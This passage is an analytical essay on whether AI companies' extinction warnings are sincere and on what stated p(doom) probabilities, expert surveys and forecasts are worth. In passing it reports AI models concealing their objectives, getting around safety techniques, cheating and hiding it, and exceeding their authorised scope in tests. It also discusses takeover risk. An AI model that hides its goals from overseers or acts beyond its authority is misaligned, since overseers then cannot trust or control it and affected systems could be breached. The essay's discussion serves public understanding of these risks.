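The companies that profit most from AI mostly play down the danger, which also counts against the hype theory. If talk of extinction sold AI, we would expect them to talk about it constantly. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, told WIRED in 2023 that he was not at all worried about AGI arriving. Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder, has called the idea of an AI overlord overhyped. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, who has perhaps gained more from the boom than anyone, told the New Yorker that he had never worried about the technology and compared it to a microwave oven. In *Genius Makers*, the journalist Cade Metz describes a dinner in 2014 at which Zuckerberg tried to persuade Musk to tone down his warnings, because he did not want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook would do harm.

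Reassuring the public therefore looks like the usual commercial strategy in AI, as it was in tobacco. A smaller company might still do well by warning of danger instead. The State of AI, a little-known website, argues that talking about extinction was for years an easy way for Anthropic to present itself as more careful than its competitors. That is plausible for Anthropic, which sells to businesses that value caution and recruits people who worry about safety, but it fits OpenAI less well.

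Altman's own record fits it badly. As OpenAI grew rich, he talked about extinction less. In late 2023 he said he did not think everyone was going to go extinct, and his 2024 essay "The Intelligence Age" does not mention the possibility. By September 2026, Axios reports, he and other OpenAI leaders were describing AI as entering a frightening and uncontrollable phase. If he were using fear to raise money, he chose strange years to stop. Commercial pressure may well have affected what he said, but it seems to have made him quieter. (He may also just have become less worried for a while.)

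People with no AI company to promote have been at least as worried. Hinton left Google in 2023 so that he could discuss the dangers without considering the effect on the company. Bengio stayed in academia when many of his peers joined technology companies. Neither is completely disinterested, because the warnings have brought both of them much attention and Bengio now leads a non-profit that raises money to develop safer AI. But they have little to gain if Anthropic's shares rise, and both are in effect saying that their life's work may have been a mistake.

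Some employees have also given up money or risked losing it to speak out, which is very hard to explain as marketing. Coxon left Anthropic before his shares vested. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he expected to lose shares that made up most of his family's wealth. OpenAI let him keep the shares after journalists reported its threat to take them away, but he did not know that would happen when he refused.

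This evidence is strongest for the people who left the companies, not for those who run them. A cynic could accept that Coxon and Kokotajlo were sincere and still think executives make use of sincere employees.

### What the companies lobbied for

One way to test the capture theory is to look at what companies ask for when lawmakers are considering an actual law. At a Senate hearing in May 2023, Altman proposed a government agency that would license the most capable models. The theory predicts this kind of request, because small competitors might have struggled to obtain a licence.

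Yet a month later TIME published documents showing that OpenAI had pressed European officials in 2022 to soften the planned AI Act. The company argued that GPT-3, its general-purpose model, was not a high-risk system in itself. In 2024 OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed California's Senate Bill 1047, which would have required developers of the most expensive models to take precautions against catastrophe. The governor vetoed it. The bill largely spared small companies, so it may have offered large ones little protection from competition. Still, one might have expected a company that believed its models could kill everyone to accept the bill.

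OpenAI's record in those years suggests that, like an ordinary company, it favored regulation in general but disliked most specific regulations. That is evidence against the capture theory and, to some extent, against the sincerity of the warnings.

Anthropic's record is different. It asked for amendments that weakened the California bill, then told the governor that the benefits of the amended version probably outweighed the drawbacks. A year later it endorsed a narrower California transparency law. The legislation Amodei proposed in November 2026 would bind his own company and mostly exempt companies far from the frontier.

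This looks more like sincere belief than an attempt at regulatory capture, with an important exception. Amodei also wants tighter controls on chip exports to China and measures against distillation, both of which would directly protect Anthropic's position. His national-security reasons may be good, but because his company stands to benefit so directly, his word alone should count for little here.

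Anthropic has also lost business over a principle. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Trump told federal agencies in February to stop using the company's technology after it refused to allow every lawful use, including mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Department of War then designated the company a supply-chain risk. A trial court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but an appeals panel upheld the designation in September. This conflict is some evidence that the company isn't mainly trying to capture the American government.

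### Whether the warnings distract people

A sincere warning could still draw attention away from other problems, so the claim about distraction is separate from the question of motive. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the claim in three experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. They published the results in 2025 as *Existential Risk Narratives about AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms*.

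Hoes and Gilardi showed some participants news headlines that presented AI as a possible catastrophe, and showed others headlines about its immediate effects on society, such as bias, or about its benefits. They then asked participants how concerned they were about various risks. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe, but did not make them less worried about present harms. Whichever headlines they read, people were much more worried about present harms than about extinction.

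This is good evidence against the idea that worrying more about one danger makes people worry less about another. It does not settle whether legislators and newspapers that give more time to one danger give less to another. A committee cannot spend the same afternoon on both superintelligence and biased hiring software, even if every member cares about both. The online experiment also measured opinions shortly after people read a few headlines, whereas Gebru, Bender and others were complaining largely about years of funding and political attention.

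### The prospectus

When Coxon resigned, Anthropic was a few weeks from having to describe its risks in a document that its officers and directors would sign. The State of AI predicted that this would end the period in which talking about extinction had few consequences. In Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026), business reporters wondered how Anthropic's lawyers would handle the subject, and how OpenAI's lawyers, who were working on that company's own listing, would do so.

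Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which became public on 26 October, says that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and acknowledges that people inside the company share this concern. According to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, risk factors take up 93 of the filing's 335 pages, compared with 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's prospectus.

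Lawyers write the risk factors in a prospectus largely to protect the company. Shareholders can sue a company for omitting an important risk but can hardly ever sue it for listing too many. A finance professor told CBS News, in *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, that companies commonly disclose a sprawling set of risks. Once several employees had publicly said that AI might kill everyone, a careful lawyer would have included that risk even if every executive privately thought it absurd. The warning in the prospectus therefore adds little to the evidence that executives believe it.

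Some details are more informative. Anthropic tells investors that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure how well aligned they are may decline as a result. It says its models increasingly do its safety research, so misaligned behaviour could undermine that research. It also says the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic incident. These are specific claims about the company's own products, and it would be strange to make them to prospective shareholders if they were false.

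Zvi argues in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic plays down the danger a good deal in the filing to sound like a normal company, which is nearly the opposite of what critics who complain of hype say. He finds that Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly and treats alignment mostly as a routine problem. If he is right, Anthropic warns the public more strongly than it warns investors, the reverse of what a company using fear to sell shares would do.

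He also notes that Anthropic presents recursive self-improvement as central to its business and claims it will lose to its rivals without it. David Hsu of the Wharton School told CBS News that the company is asking investors to fund a race towards more autonomous AI while acknowledging that capability could outpace safety. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, complains that the filing covers little of the risk to people other than investors, and wants AI companies to write a second prospectus for the public. Anthropic warns in the filing that it may develop models too fast to make them safe, and that this could harm its business.

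### Pauses and broken promises

A company's sacrifices are better evidence of its beliefs than its writing, and in 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic paused or delayed work on their models. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI stopped part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), and it held back its largest planned training run of that kind until 28 August. Anthropic, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), said it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September OpenAI halted most training and testing that involved tool use for its most capable models. It then shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves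 new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). In November Anthropic delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks.

Delays like these are expensive when a new model can win or lose customers within a month. But most of them followed an embarrassing incident, and a company that didn't fear human extinction might have done the same. An agent that exceeds its authority could break into the systems of customers or strangers, and the company would be sued. Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra is good evidence that OpenAI takes unreliable agents seriously, but much weaker evidence that it expects superintelligence to kill people. The cost was also limited, since OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November.

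The delay at Anthropic is harder to explain as damage control, because it concerned a model that did not exist yet and came just as the company was selling its shares.

Some of Anthropic's conduct points the other way. In its safety framework, the company used to promise to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. It rewrote the framework in February 2026 so that the promise no longer applied if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Anthropic loosened this promise, the one that had most to do with losing control of AI, in the same month that it broke with the federal government and accepted a serious loss rather than give up its limits on surveillance and weapons.

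People who believe in the danger can defend the change with the familiar argument that a company which stops alone lets a less careful one take the lead. But a company that simply did not want to pause would make the same argument, and the promise was valuable to outsiders because it did not depend on what competitors did.

On the day the shares began trading, Amodei made a much stronger promise. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* quotes him as saying that Anthropic will pace training and deployment, "taking as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems are safe. He added that it would not bend to business or political pressure. Read literally, this commits Anthropic to waiting even if its rivals do not. Zvi, however, takes the prospectus to mean that Anthropic will let in outside evaluators on its own but will slow down only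 if the rest of the industry does too. On these readings, the promise and the prospectus cannot both fully describe what the company will do.

Anthropic's finances will make the promise harder to keep. The company raised $81.3 billion in its initial public offering, a record according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The Tech Portal reports that the company has also committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. Its third-quarter revenue was just under $17 billion, so the commitments equal about 13 years of revenue at that rate. The commitments make sense only if Anthropic expects to grow enormously, and a long pause would threaten that growth.

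Clark has offered spending of this kind as proof that developers believe their own forecasts. The spending is good evidence that they expect AI to become very capable, but no evidence that they think it is dangerous. The founders keep 50.1% of the votes on most matters, so they cannot easily blame new shareholders for what happens next.

### How much a warning should change anyone's mind

An executive's public warning is only weak evidence of sincerity if he would probably also issue it as marketing. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a reader thinks an executive is equally likely to believe sincerely in the danger or to be only marketing. A believer would issue a public warning with a probability of 90%, and a marketer with a probability of 75%, since warnings attract attention. A believer is therefore 1.2 times as likely as a marketer to issue one, so the warning raises the reader's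 probability that the executive is sincere from 50% to about 55%.

Suppose the executive then does something expensive, such as cancelling a profitable product, and that 30% of believers would do this but only 5% of marketers. The odds that the executive is sincere rise sixfold, to 7.2 to 1, or a probability of 88%.

An executive's sincerity may be only weak evidence that the danger is serious. Suppose the reader starts with a 20% probability that it is. He thinks an executive would believe in the danger 70% of the time if it were serious and 45% of the time if it were not. He sets the second figure that high because AI companies attract people who already expect great things of AI, and colleagues influence one another. These figures fit the even odds of sincerity he started with, since 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.45 = 0.5. If he became certain that the executive was sincere, his probability that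 the danger is serious would rise to 0.14 ÷ 0.5, or 28%. If he became certain that the warnings were only marketing, it would fall to 12%.

| What the reader has seen | Probability of sincerity | Probability that the danger is serious |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50% | 20% |
| A public warning | 55% | 21% |
| A warning and a costly act | 88% | 26% |
| Proof of sincerity | 100% | 28% |

The third row depends heavily on how often a marketer would make the same sacrifice. If fear of lawsuits would lead 20% of marketers to cancel the product, the probability of sincerity reaches only 64%, and the probability of serious danger about 22%. The pauses that followed Hugging Face are limited as evidence for roughly the same reason, since a marketer might also have paused.

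Someone who trusts developers' judgement more would think them less than 45% likely to believe in the danger if there were none, and would be moved further by proof of their sincerity. At 10%, for example, that proof would raise a 20% probability of danger to 64%. Most of the disagreement is therefore about how likely developers are to be sincerely mistaken, and Coxon's shares and Kokotajlo's refusal are almost no evidence of that.

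## What a stated probability of catastrophe is worth

A developer's estimate of a 10% chance of catastrophe, even if sincere, tells the public very little unless people know which event it refers to, what period it covers, and how the developer arrived at it. People in the field call such a figure a "p(doom)", the probability of doom, and often compare one person's with another's as though everyone had answered the same question.

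### The figures people quote

Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC in September 2026 that one in ten was "not an unreasonable estimate" of the risk that AI will wipe out humanity in the next ten years. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* reports that he also said in the interview that nobody knows how to estimate it. Axios collected figures from Musk and Amodei, and an older one from Hinton. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) adds two of the highest figures, from Geoffrey Irving and from Marcus Williams of OpenAI. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) contrasts the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy with LeCun. Wennerberg quotes the safety researcher Buck Shlegeris in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?* (2026). The figure for Christiano comes from the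 headline of Constantin's report.

| Person | Figure | Event | Period or condition, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger | More than 10% | AI kills all humans | Next decade |
| Hinton, September 2026 | About 10% | AI kills all humans | A decade |
| Hinton, earlier | 10% to 20% | Human extinction | None |
| Musk | Up to 20% | Human extinction | None |
| Amodei | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" | None |
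| Irving | About 50% | Human extinction | None |
| Williams | 70% | Human extinction | Three years, without regulation or a coordinated slowdown |
| Christiano | About 10% | AI takeover | Next year |
| Shlegeris | Perhaps 20% | Death, enslavement, or enough collateral damage to end normal life | One year |
| Soares and Yudkowsky | Stated as certain | Everyone dies | If anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods |
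| Yampolskiy | 99% | Existential catastrophe | None |
| LeCun | Effectively zero | Existential catastrophe | None |

Amodei's 25% and Hubinger's 10% could be consistent, because Amodei's is the probability that things go really badly and Hubinger's is the probability of human extinction. Things could go really badly without extinction, for example if a dictator used AI to take power permanently. Shlegeris's event is broader still, since it includes the side effects of a major war.

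People tend to leave out the time period when they repeat a probability. Hinton's range of 10% to 20%, given in December 2024, covered the next 30 years. Spread evenly, 20% over 30 years is about 0.7% a year, while his newer figure of 10% over ten years is about 1% a year. The newer figure sounds lower but implies a higher yearly risk. Sometimes people repeat the period and leave out the probability. RadarOnline's headline about Alex Turner's October speech said that AI could kill mankind in the next decade, but gave no probability.

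The conditions an estimate assumes can matter as much as the period it covers. Suppose Williams thought there was an even chance of regulation that would cut the risk from 70% to 10%. His overall estimate would then be 40%, even though he would still put the risk without regulation at 70%.

The word "catastrophic" is no more consistent. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a late-2025 survey in which 272 experts rated 24 risks over three rounds. They gave 18 of the risks more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years if people carried on as usual. But the survey's examples of a catastrophic outcome were more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. A bad enough cyberattack could cost $100 billion without killing anybody, so we can infer hardly anything about extinction from the result.

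### The AI Impacts surveys

A survey at least puts the same question to many people. The best-known series comes from AI Impacts, a research group that polled AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 survey of 2,778 people who had published in leading conferences and journals. The general question was how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

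Among the 1,321 people who answered the question, the median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. The mean is much higher because a minority gave very large numbers. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reanalyzes the answers and shows that the middle 90% ran from 0% to 70%.

The AI Impacts survey question sets no deadline and combines two outcomes, human extinction and a future in which people survive but permanently lose control. Someone who answered 10% might have meant a 1% chance of the first and a 9% chance of the second. Aaron Scher of MIRI mentioned only extinction when he told TVW that the median view in the survey was something like a 10% chance that the technology "kills us all".

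Wording also changed the answers. AI Impacts asked some researchers about the chance that human inability to control advanced AI would cause the same outcome, and their median was 10%, twice the median for the general question. The higher figure is odd, because losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause that outcome. Different people answered the two versions, so nobody contradicted themselves, but the gap suggests that naming a specific cause of disaster makes the disaster seem more likely. A version limited to the next 100 years had a median of 5%, the same as the version with no time limit. In the peer-reviewed paper, Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart report that between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance, depending on the wording.

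AI Impacts collected the answers for the newest edition of its survey in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian account of the results, gives a median of 10% and a mean of 18.3% for the general question. Across all three wordings, 51% of respondents gave a probability of at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

The median doubled from 5% to 10%, but the mean rose by only about two percentage points. People usually answer such questions in round numbers, so the median can jump from one round number to the next when a modest share of respondents change their answers. The answers also predate nearly everything that has since alarmed developers, including the attack on Hugging Face.

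Hanania notes in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that a quarter of the researchers put the probability of catastrophe at 1% or less and a quarter put it at 25% or more. He concludes that the field can't agree on anything. That slightly overstates the disagreement, since about three-quarters of them gave at least 1%, which is a high probability for an event this bad.

### Who answers

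AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations for its December 2024 survey. About 10% of the people invited replied, and it analysed 1,580 of the replies. Of the respondents, 51% put the probability of catastrophe at 10% or higher. If everyone who didn't reply would have given a lower figure, only about 5% of the people invited would hold that view. If they would all have given 10% or higher, the share would be about 95%. Neither extreme is plausible, but the response rate alone cannot rule them out.

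Some people refuse to take surveys because they dislike the questions. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take the 2023 survey after reading it. He told *Scientific American* for its article *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that many of the questions took the perspective of people who already believe in existential risk. If other sceptics also declined, the survey's estimates of risk are too high.

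The survey probably also missed many of the people who know most about the newest models, which may push the results the other way. Its organisers think it underrepresents researchers at the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less in the conferences and journals AI Impacts sampled from. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* and found the academics more sceptical of explosive progress than the company staff. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, argues in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that critics underrate its methods, partly because the group described the 2022 edition too briefly.

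Self-selected audiences can give very different answers. Before a public event about AI risk at Harvard University, attendees gave a mean answer of 50.5% to a similar question, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). By contrast, Portfolio mentions a study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern when asked an open question. That does not contradict AI Impacts, because a person can put extinction at 10% and still worry more about something that is already happening.

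Expertise in building AI is also different from expertise in its dangers. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* found that many highly skilled machine learning researchers had little exposure to basic AI safety concepts. If they learned the arguments, they might become more worried, or they might find the arguments unconvincing.

### The 2022 tournament

In late 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute tried to do more than poll people with its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. AI experts, superforecasters and others spent months making forecasts and trying to change one another's minds, and the institute paid them for doing so. If they disagreed mostly because they hadn't heard the other side's arguments, their estimates should have converged.

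The median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%, about an eighth as much. The experts also disagreed among themselves, with a quarter giving 0.25% or less and a quarter giving 12% or more. According to the institute's report, few people changed their minds, even among the most active participants. A follow-up study traced many of the disagreements to differences in worldview that go well beyond AI.

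Superforecasters' record is less reason than usual to prefer their lower probability of catastrophe, because it comes mostly from geopolitics and because Todd found that they underestimated AI progress since early 2025 by more than AI experts did. Anyone who expects AI to improve slowly will also expect less danger from it by a given date. Todd's finding does not show that the experts were right about what powerful AI would do.

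Experts disagree even when the catastrophe is precisely defined. The newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 researchers and experts how likely extinction, or a comparable permanent loss of human control, was before 2050. Three mathematics professors at Chalmers University of Technology in Gothenburg gave estimates of 60% to 80%, according to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*. Others thought the risk was low, and some said that nobody knows enough to give a number.

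### The objection that nobody can forecast extinction

Narayanan and Kapoor side with the people who declined to give a number. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, published in 2024, they argue that governments should not base policy on a probability of extinction by AI, because none of the ways to justify such a number works. They republished it in 2026 because they thought the newer estimates were no more rigorous. They don't object to forecasting in general, and the new preface in AI as Normal Technology mentions that Narayanan advises the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel.

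The usual way to estimate a probability is to count similar cases. An insurer estimates a driver's risk from the accidents of comparable drivers, whom statisticians call a reference class. Extinction by AI has no such class. Forecasters have tried animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people, but none of these shows how likely anyone is to build superintelligence or lose control of it. Counting the deaths that AI has caused so far would not help either. titotal points out in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that this would probably give a very low probability, but only for today's technology.

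Another way to get a probability is to calculate it from a theory. Astronomers have counted thousands of small asteroid impacts and have an equation for how the frequency falls as the size rises. They can use it to estimate the frequency of impacts large enough to destroy civilisation, even though none has been observed. Nobody has a similar equation for technological progress or for how governments will react to it.

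Without data or a theory, a forecaster can only ask people to trust his judgement, which they might do if he had a good record. But nobody has a record of forecasting human extinction, and someone who is good at predicting elections may be bad at this. Narayanan and Kapoor add that overstating the risk of rare events barely affects a forecaster's score. In their example, one forecaster always gives the true probability, and another does the same except that she never goes below 1%. She could overstate a one-in-a-million risk ten thousandfold, but it would take around 100 million forecasts to show reliably that she was worse.

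That figure assumes that the forecasters judge different events and that the exaggeration affects only risks below 1%. Under the same scoring rule, about 100,000 forecasts would be enough if they judged the same events, or about 1,000 if the second forecaster never gave a probability below 10%. Most of the disputed estimates are 10% or more, so a general habit of exaggerating that much should show up in the record of someone who makes many forecasts. But a person could be accurate about elections and exaggerate only about AI. Such a record would not reveal that, so the missing reference class is the more serious problem.

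Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect the estimates are too high. People often go into AI because they believe it will change the world, and in the safety community a high p(doom) can be a sign of commitment. They add that published figures may become a starting point for later ones, so estimates could converge without new evidence.

Kauk put AI Impacts' general question to 241 language models and got a median estimate of 10%, with the middle 90% of answers between 3.5% and 15.8%. About 18% of the models' explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters. Kauk thinks the models are probably repeating what people have written, including the published polls. Someone who asked several chatbots might therefore wrongly conclude that researchers agree.

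Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that forecasters have no special knowledge that makes their guesses about extinction better than anyone else's. This seems right for some parts of the question but not all. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer gives an 80% chance that somebody builds superintelligence within ten years, a 50% chance that it is dangerously misaligned, and a 25% chance that people then fail to stop it. Multiplying these gives 10%. A sceptic who says 40%, 10% and 10% gets 0.4%.

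The developer may know more than most people about the 80%, because developers have forecast capabilities fairly well. He also has some evidence about the 50% from models that cheat and hide it, although those models are much weaker than a superintelligence would be. He knows little more than anyone else about the 25%, which depends on governments, armies and luck. The example also shows that moderate disagreements at each step can produce final estimates that differ by a factor of 25.

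### Why decisions need a number anyway

Critics of Narayanan and Kapoor can accept that the numbers are unreliable and still argue that governments need them. Suppose a safety measure would cost $100 billion and cut the chance of a catastrophe by a tenth, and that the catastrophe would cost $100 trillion, roughly a year of the world's output. The measure is worth its cost if the chance of catastrophe is above 1%. An official who accepts these figures but rejects the measure as too expensive is acting as though the chance were below 1%, even if he refuses to name a number. If he named one, other people could at least dispute it.

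A rough estimate can also be good enough. The official in the example only needs to know whether the chance is above 1%, so 5% and 50% lead to the same decision. A reader responding to Hanania similarly thought that 2% and 17% chances of extinction called for much the same policies.

*a case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply by a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, argues that probabilities also make people accountable, because others can check who was right. That is a good argument for forecasts of AI progress but a much weaker one for forecasts of extinction, since nobody would be left to check. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a survey from May and June 2026, may partly solve this problem. Its panellists also forecast smaller AI disasters and losses from cybercrime, which people can compare with what happens.

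Wide disagreement is also a poor reason to assume that the risk is zero. Someone who thinks there is a 90% chance that LeCun is right and a 10% chance that Hubinger is should put the risk at about 1%. Narayanan and Kapoor had written that restricting AI development was unnecessary and likely to increase existential risk. One reader of the 2024 essay objected that if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how they could be confident of that.

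Narayanan and Kapoor's best answer is that a method like this can justify almost anything. If a disaster is bad enough, even a tiny made-up probability of it seems to justify drastic action, as in Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because the possible loss is infinite. This objection is strong against acting on a probability of one in a billion but weaker against 1% or 10%, although Narayanan and Kapoor would reply that nobody has shown the true figure to be that high. They want governments to choose policies that help across a wide range of estimates and would be worthwhile even if the risk were negligible. The same reader asked why the policies should not also have to work if the risk is high.

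A government also needs to know how much a particular policy would change the risk, which a p(doom) does not provide. A forecaster may give a low figure because he expects strict regulation. Using that figure to argue against regulation would be like cancelling a mission to deflect an asteroid because astronomers expect the mission to succeed. The institute's 2026 survey asked for some forecasts under specific scenarios of AI progress, but forecasts under specific policies would be even more useful.

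### The comparison with nuclear power

Safety researchers often compare their estimates with the risks that other industries accept. Axios wrote that almost nobody would tolerate a 10% risk from a plane, a drug or a nuclear reactor.

Hubinger's minimum estimate of the chance that everyone dies is 10%. If that risk is spread evenly over ten years, the yearly risk *p* satisfies (1 − *p*)¹⁰ = 0.9, which makes *p* about 1%. This is about 100 times the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's benchmark of one in 10,000 a year per reactor for core damage, in which a reactor's fuel overheats and begins to fail.

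The comparison is unfair in two opposing ways. The benchmark applies to a single reactor, while Hubinger's estimate covers the whole world. With a little over 400 power reactors operating, a one-in-10,000 chance per reactor would mean about a 4% chance of core damage somewhere each year, which is higher than 1%. But core damage is far less serious than extinction. The reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted in 1979 without directly killing anybody.

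The two numbers also come from very different kinds of work. To estimate how often core damage would occur, engineers list the sequences of failures that could cause it, work out how often each would happen, and add up those frequencies. For example, a plant might lose grid power once every 20 years. If its backup generators all failed one time in 1,000, and operators then failed to restore cooling one time in ten, this sequence would damage the core about five times in a million years. Engineers get many of these inputs from tests and maintenance records, but they rely more on judgement for human error.

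They can then compare the total with experience. The world's power reactors have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years, and five have had major core melts, one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima. That is about one melt per 4,000 reactor-years, a higher rate than the benchmark. Many of those reactor-years involved older designs, and a single tsunami caused three of the five melts, but regulators still have reason to question optimistic calculations.

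Nobody can check Hubinger's figure in this way. An engineer's frequency describes how often something would happen over many years of operating similar reactors, whereas Hubinger's 10% describes how strongly he believes that something will happen once. His figure may be reasonable in the sense that he would treat it like the chance of drawing the one red ball from a bag of ten, but he has no set of similar worlds in which to count catastrophes. Spreading the 10% evenly over a decade is also artificial, because the people who give such estimates expect most of the danger to come after someone builds much more capable systems.

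The comparison with nuclear reactors is more useful for deciding who should have to prove what. Before loading fuel, a company has to show a regulator that its reactor is safe enough. If its engineers said that nobody knew how to estimate the chance of a disaster, the regulator would refuse a licence. By that standard, Hinton's remark that nobody knows how to estimate the risk is a reason for caution, even though it undermines his 10% estimate.

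Narayanan and Kapoor think those who want restrictions are the ones who must defend their estimates, because a government that restricts what people may do has to justify this with more than a belief that reasonable people can reject. Governments treat most new software this way, but they ask more of the makers of reactors, airliners and new medicines, largely because a failure can kill people who had no way to judge the risk for themselves.
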